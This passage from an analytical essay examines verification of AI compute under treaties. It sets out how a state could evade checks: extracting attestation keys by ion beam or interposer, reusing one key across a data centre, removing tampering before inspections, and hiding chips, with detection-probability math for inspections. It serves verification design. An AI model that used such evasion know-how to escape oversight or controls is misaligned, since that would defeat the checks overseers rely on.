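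Ansari considers tampering during manufacture a more serious state threat than attacks on individual chips, because one back door would affect an entire production run. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a circuit without altering its visible layout, by changing only its doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. A year later Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes through a charge effect like the one Zonenberg's team used on the RP2350. An inspector would still have to search billions of transistors to find them.

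Few states have easy access to an advanced factory, though, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A saboteur also has to act early. Thiergart and colleagues warn AI companies to agree security features with chip makers before the design is final, and anyone trying to weaken those features faces much the same deadline.

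A state that could pressure a manufacturer might not need a hardware attack. According to *TEE Anchor*, the manufacturer knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key, derived from a seed that AMD manages for each company. A state that obtained one of these seeds could presumably forge attestation reports in that company's name.

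No public evidence shows that a government has demanded a copy of a chip's secret key. The United States could do so, and so could other states. China, for example, would have the same advantage over a data centre full of Huawei chips. An inspector who took the chip apart would find nothing wrong with it, because the weakness would be the copy of the key that someone else held.

### The price of secrecy

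A prover's advantages are useful only if it can stay hidden. An openly hostile attacker can fail 100 times and try again, whereas a covert adversary can lose everything by failing once. Cankaya, following the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, says that a verifier deters cheating when

$$pC > G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain. If being caught would cost a state ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection probability just above 10% would be enough. But a state might expect secret AI work to give it a decisive military lead. $G$ could then be larger than $C$, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Nobody can put reliable numbers on either.

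Covert cheating also has to go undetected nearly every time. If an attack escapes notice on 99% of machines, the prover has a 90% chance of going undetected across ten machines but only a 37% chance across 100.

Using several kinds of verification makes a violation harder to hide. If each of the six layers proposed by Baker and colleagues had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, at least one would expose it 88% of the time. But a state would look for a method that avoids several layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the layers that rely on chips and monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress.

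The layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, work better when more people know the secret. If each participant had a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, a team of 20 would have a 90% chance of keeping it for five years, and a team of 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance. On that assumption, an operation on the OC5 scale would probably be exposed unless most of its staff didn't know its purpose.

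Closed states have done far better than that. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but got a detailed account from inside only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. The convention has no inspection system, and the two sides began visiting each other's sites only in 1991. Petrie and Aarne cite it as a case where surprise inspections made cheating harder, but it is better evidence of how long a state can cheat when nobody inspects it.

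When a check finds something odd, the verifier still has to decide whether it means anything, because large data centres often have faults. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, and that Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. A prover could therefore blame a failed check or a missing chip on an ordinary fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations that would end in a finding of either error or malice, but does not say what those investigations would be.

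### When one key serves many machines

Money is a smaller obstacle to large-scale invasive attacks than Ansari suggests. Ansari argues that states' physical attacks on chips "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of them one at a time is economically implausible. With 100 ion-beam lines instead of one, however, a state could read the keys from 10,000 chips in 100 to 200 days instead of decades. At about $500,000 each, the instruments would cost about $50 million, which is well within an OC5 budget. Finding 100 trained crews and ensuring that they kept the work secret would be harder.

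Reading a key this way also destroys the chip, so the prover would be destroying its own data centre. That matters less where attestation of the AI chips relies on an ordinary processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's enclave for memory isolation and checking code. A prover could destroy the processors, which cost thousands of dollars each, and keep the much more expensive AI chips running.

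Interposer attacks scale far better. With eight AI chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. TEE.fail, which reads a key from memory traffic, takes about 15 minutes on a prepared machine. If each server took an hour in all, four technicians could extract a key from every server in about eight weeks, and the servers would still work afterwards. The technicians would first have to turn a laboratory demonstration into a routine procedure, which nobody has publicly done.

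A verifier who checks only signatures makes even that unnecessary, because one key from any genuine chip can sign for the whole data centre. The cost of cheating is

$$F + nc,$$

where $F$ is the cost of developing the attack, $c$ is the cost of each extraction and $n$ is the number of keys the prover needs. Ansari's argument assumes that $n$ is in the thousands. If keys are interchangeable, $n$ is 1. RAND makes a related point about cyber operations in general: states maintain their tools and reuse them, so one more attack costs much less than the first.

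Forcing the prover to attack every machine helps mainly by raising its risk of being caught, not its costs. If $F$ is $5 million and $c$ is $5,000, extracting one key costs about $5 million and extracting 1,250 costs about $11 million, a difference that would matter little to a state. But at a 1% risk of detection per server, a prover that tampered with all 1,250 would almost certainly be caught.

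A register of chips would force a state to use attestation keys from registered machines. *TEE Anchor* describes how to build such a register. The manufacturer's certificates already tie each attestation key to its processor's unique identifier. An organisation issues a second certificate for every identifier it has registered, and the verifier rejects reports from any other machine. This adds about five milliseconds to each check.

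The scheme assumes that attackers can't touch the registered machines, but under a treaty the prover has those machines in its own building. Registration raises $n$ from 1 to 1,250 but doesn't stop the prover from extracting the keys. The prover might also extract them before registration, when nobody is watching. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting some of a machine's identity data when it is installed, but a reset can't change a secret in the chip's fuses, such as the seed that BadFuse recovers.

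*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) also ties an enclave's report to a known building. It uses a trusted platform module in the server, with a certificate from the cloud company. The verifier checks that the module and the enclave recorded the same software at startup. In the stronger version, the enclave's report also includes a fingerprint of the module's key. An operator therefore can't run the program in a basement and forward the verifier's questions to an untampered server in the data centre.

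Rezabek and colleagues trust the owner of the data centre. Under a treaty the owner would be the suspect, so their proof would show only that the machine is in a place the suspect chose. A joint body would have to issue the certificates and guard the servers instead. *TEE Anchor* describes a possible model, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations verify where machines are and add them to a shared register by majority vote.

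Registers don't help when many chips depend on one secret, as with the wrapping key that Ermolov extracted from Intel's cheaper processors. Petrie's off-switch avoids this by storing only a public key on the chip, so the chip holds no secret to steal. To defeat the off-switch, an attacker would have to disable most of its thousands of circuits without damaging the chip, and the features of current AI chips are too small for most ion-beam editing tools. But anyone who stole the private key that authorises use could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to approve each permission.

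### What checking 60 machines would find

Most proposals don't rely on the chips alone for verification. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification features in the chip.

Suppose that 5% of the machines in a data centre show visible tampering, such as an interposer under a memory module. If inspectors open 60 machines at random, they have about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.95^{60}$) of finding at least one that was altered. That chance is nearly the same whether the data centre has 10,000 machines or 100,000.

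More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the machines has been altered and inspectors recognise the alteration with probability $q$ when they look at it, $m$ random checks find at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - fq)^m.$$

| Share of machines altered | Inspectors always recognise it | They recognise it half the time | They recognise it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
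| 1% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |

Random checks catch widespread tampering much more reliably than small-scale tampering. A prover that needs only one key and alters one machine in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance of being caught per inspection. If the verifier has tied keys to individual servers and the prover has to alter most of them, the first few checks should expose the tampering.

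Repeated inspections help if the evidence lasts. With 1% of machines altered, 12 monthly inspections of 60 machines each would find at least one altered machine more than 99.9% of the time, provided that the inspectors always recognise the alteration. If the alteration leaves no trace, $q$ is zero and they could open every machine without finding anything. An interposer that a technician fits for an hour and then removes leaves almost no trace, so inspectors who arrive the next day see an ordinary server. Continuous camera surveillance could catch the technician at work, which is one reason five of the eight proposals include cameras.

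Sampling in the factory has the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices in detail. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but with 100 compromised devices the chance would be less than 10%. If the sample did include one, the testers would still have to recognise the flaw.

A prover might also keep its forbidden work away from the inspected building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. They also expect satellites to find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips, but perhaps not smaller ones. A state with enough hidden chips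 doesn't need to break an enclave, so it might never risk using its best attack.

### Seals and warheads

A seal is supposed to leave lasting evidence of even a brief intrusion. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing whether seals do this. *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, discusses tests of about 200 types, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear safeguards. The team found that one person with readily available tools could defeat every type, usually within minutes, without leaving signs that a normal inspection would catch. Expensive electronic seals weren't reliably better than simple ones.

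Many of the attacks had cheap remedies, often just training people in what to look for, so the findings are less bad for inspectors than they sound. But the testers had far smaller budgets than an OC5 attacker, so their results are another lower bound on what a state could do.

Planners of nuclear warhead inspections have a problem much like that of AI verifiers. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a detector and computer that analyse the radiation and show only a red or green light. The warhead's owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green, so each side has reason to doubt electronics supplied by the other.

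The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed a prototype together. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to inspect warheads, partly because governments haven't agreed to such close inspections, so the delay isn't a fair test of the technology. Still, after about three decades of work, researchers have no accepted way to prove that a complex electronic device contains no hidden weakness.

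In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to get around this by building an information barrier with the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was used in the Apple II home computer. Chipmakers at that time are unlikely to have planted a back door for a future warhead inspection. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for people to check under a microscope, whereas Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion.

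Cankaya also tries to avoid trusting complicated chips. Each side distrusts any chip it didn't make, even after inspecting it. Each side checks the same records on its own processors, and the only parts both have to trust are simple analogue components that either can examine. Cameras, sensors or guards must still watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state without knowing everything that state can do.
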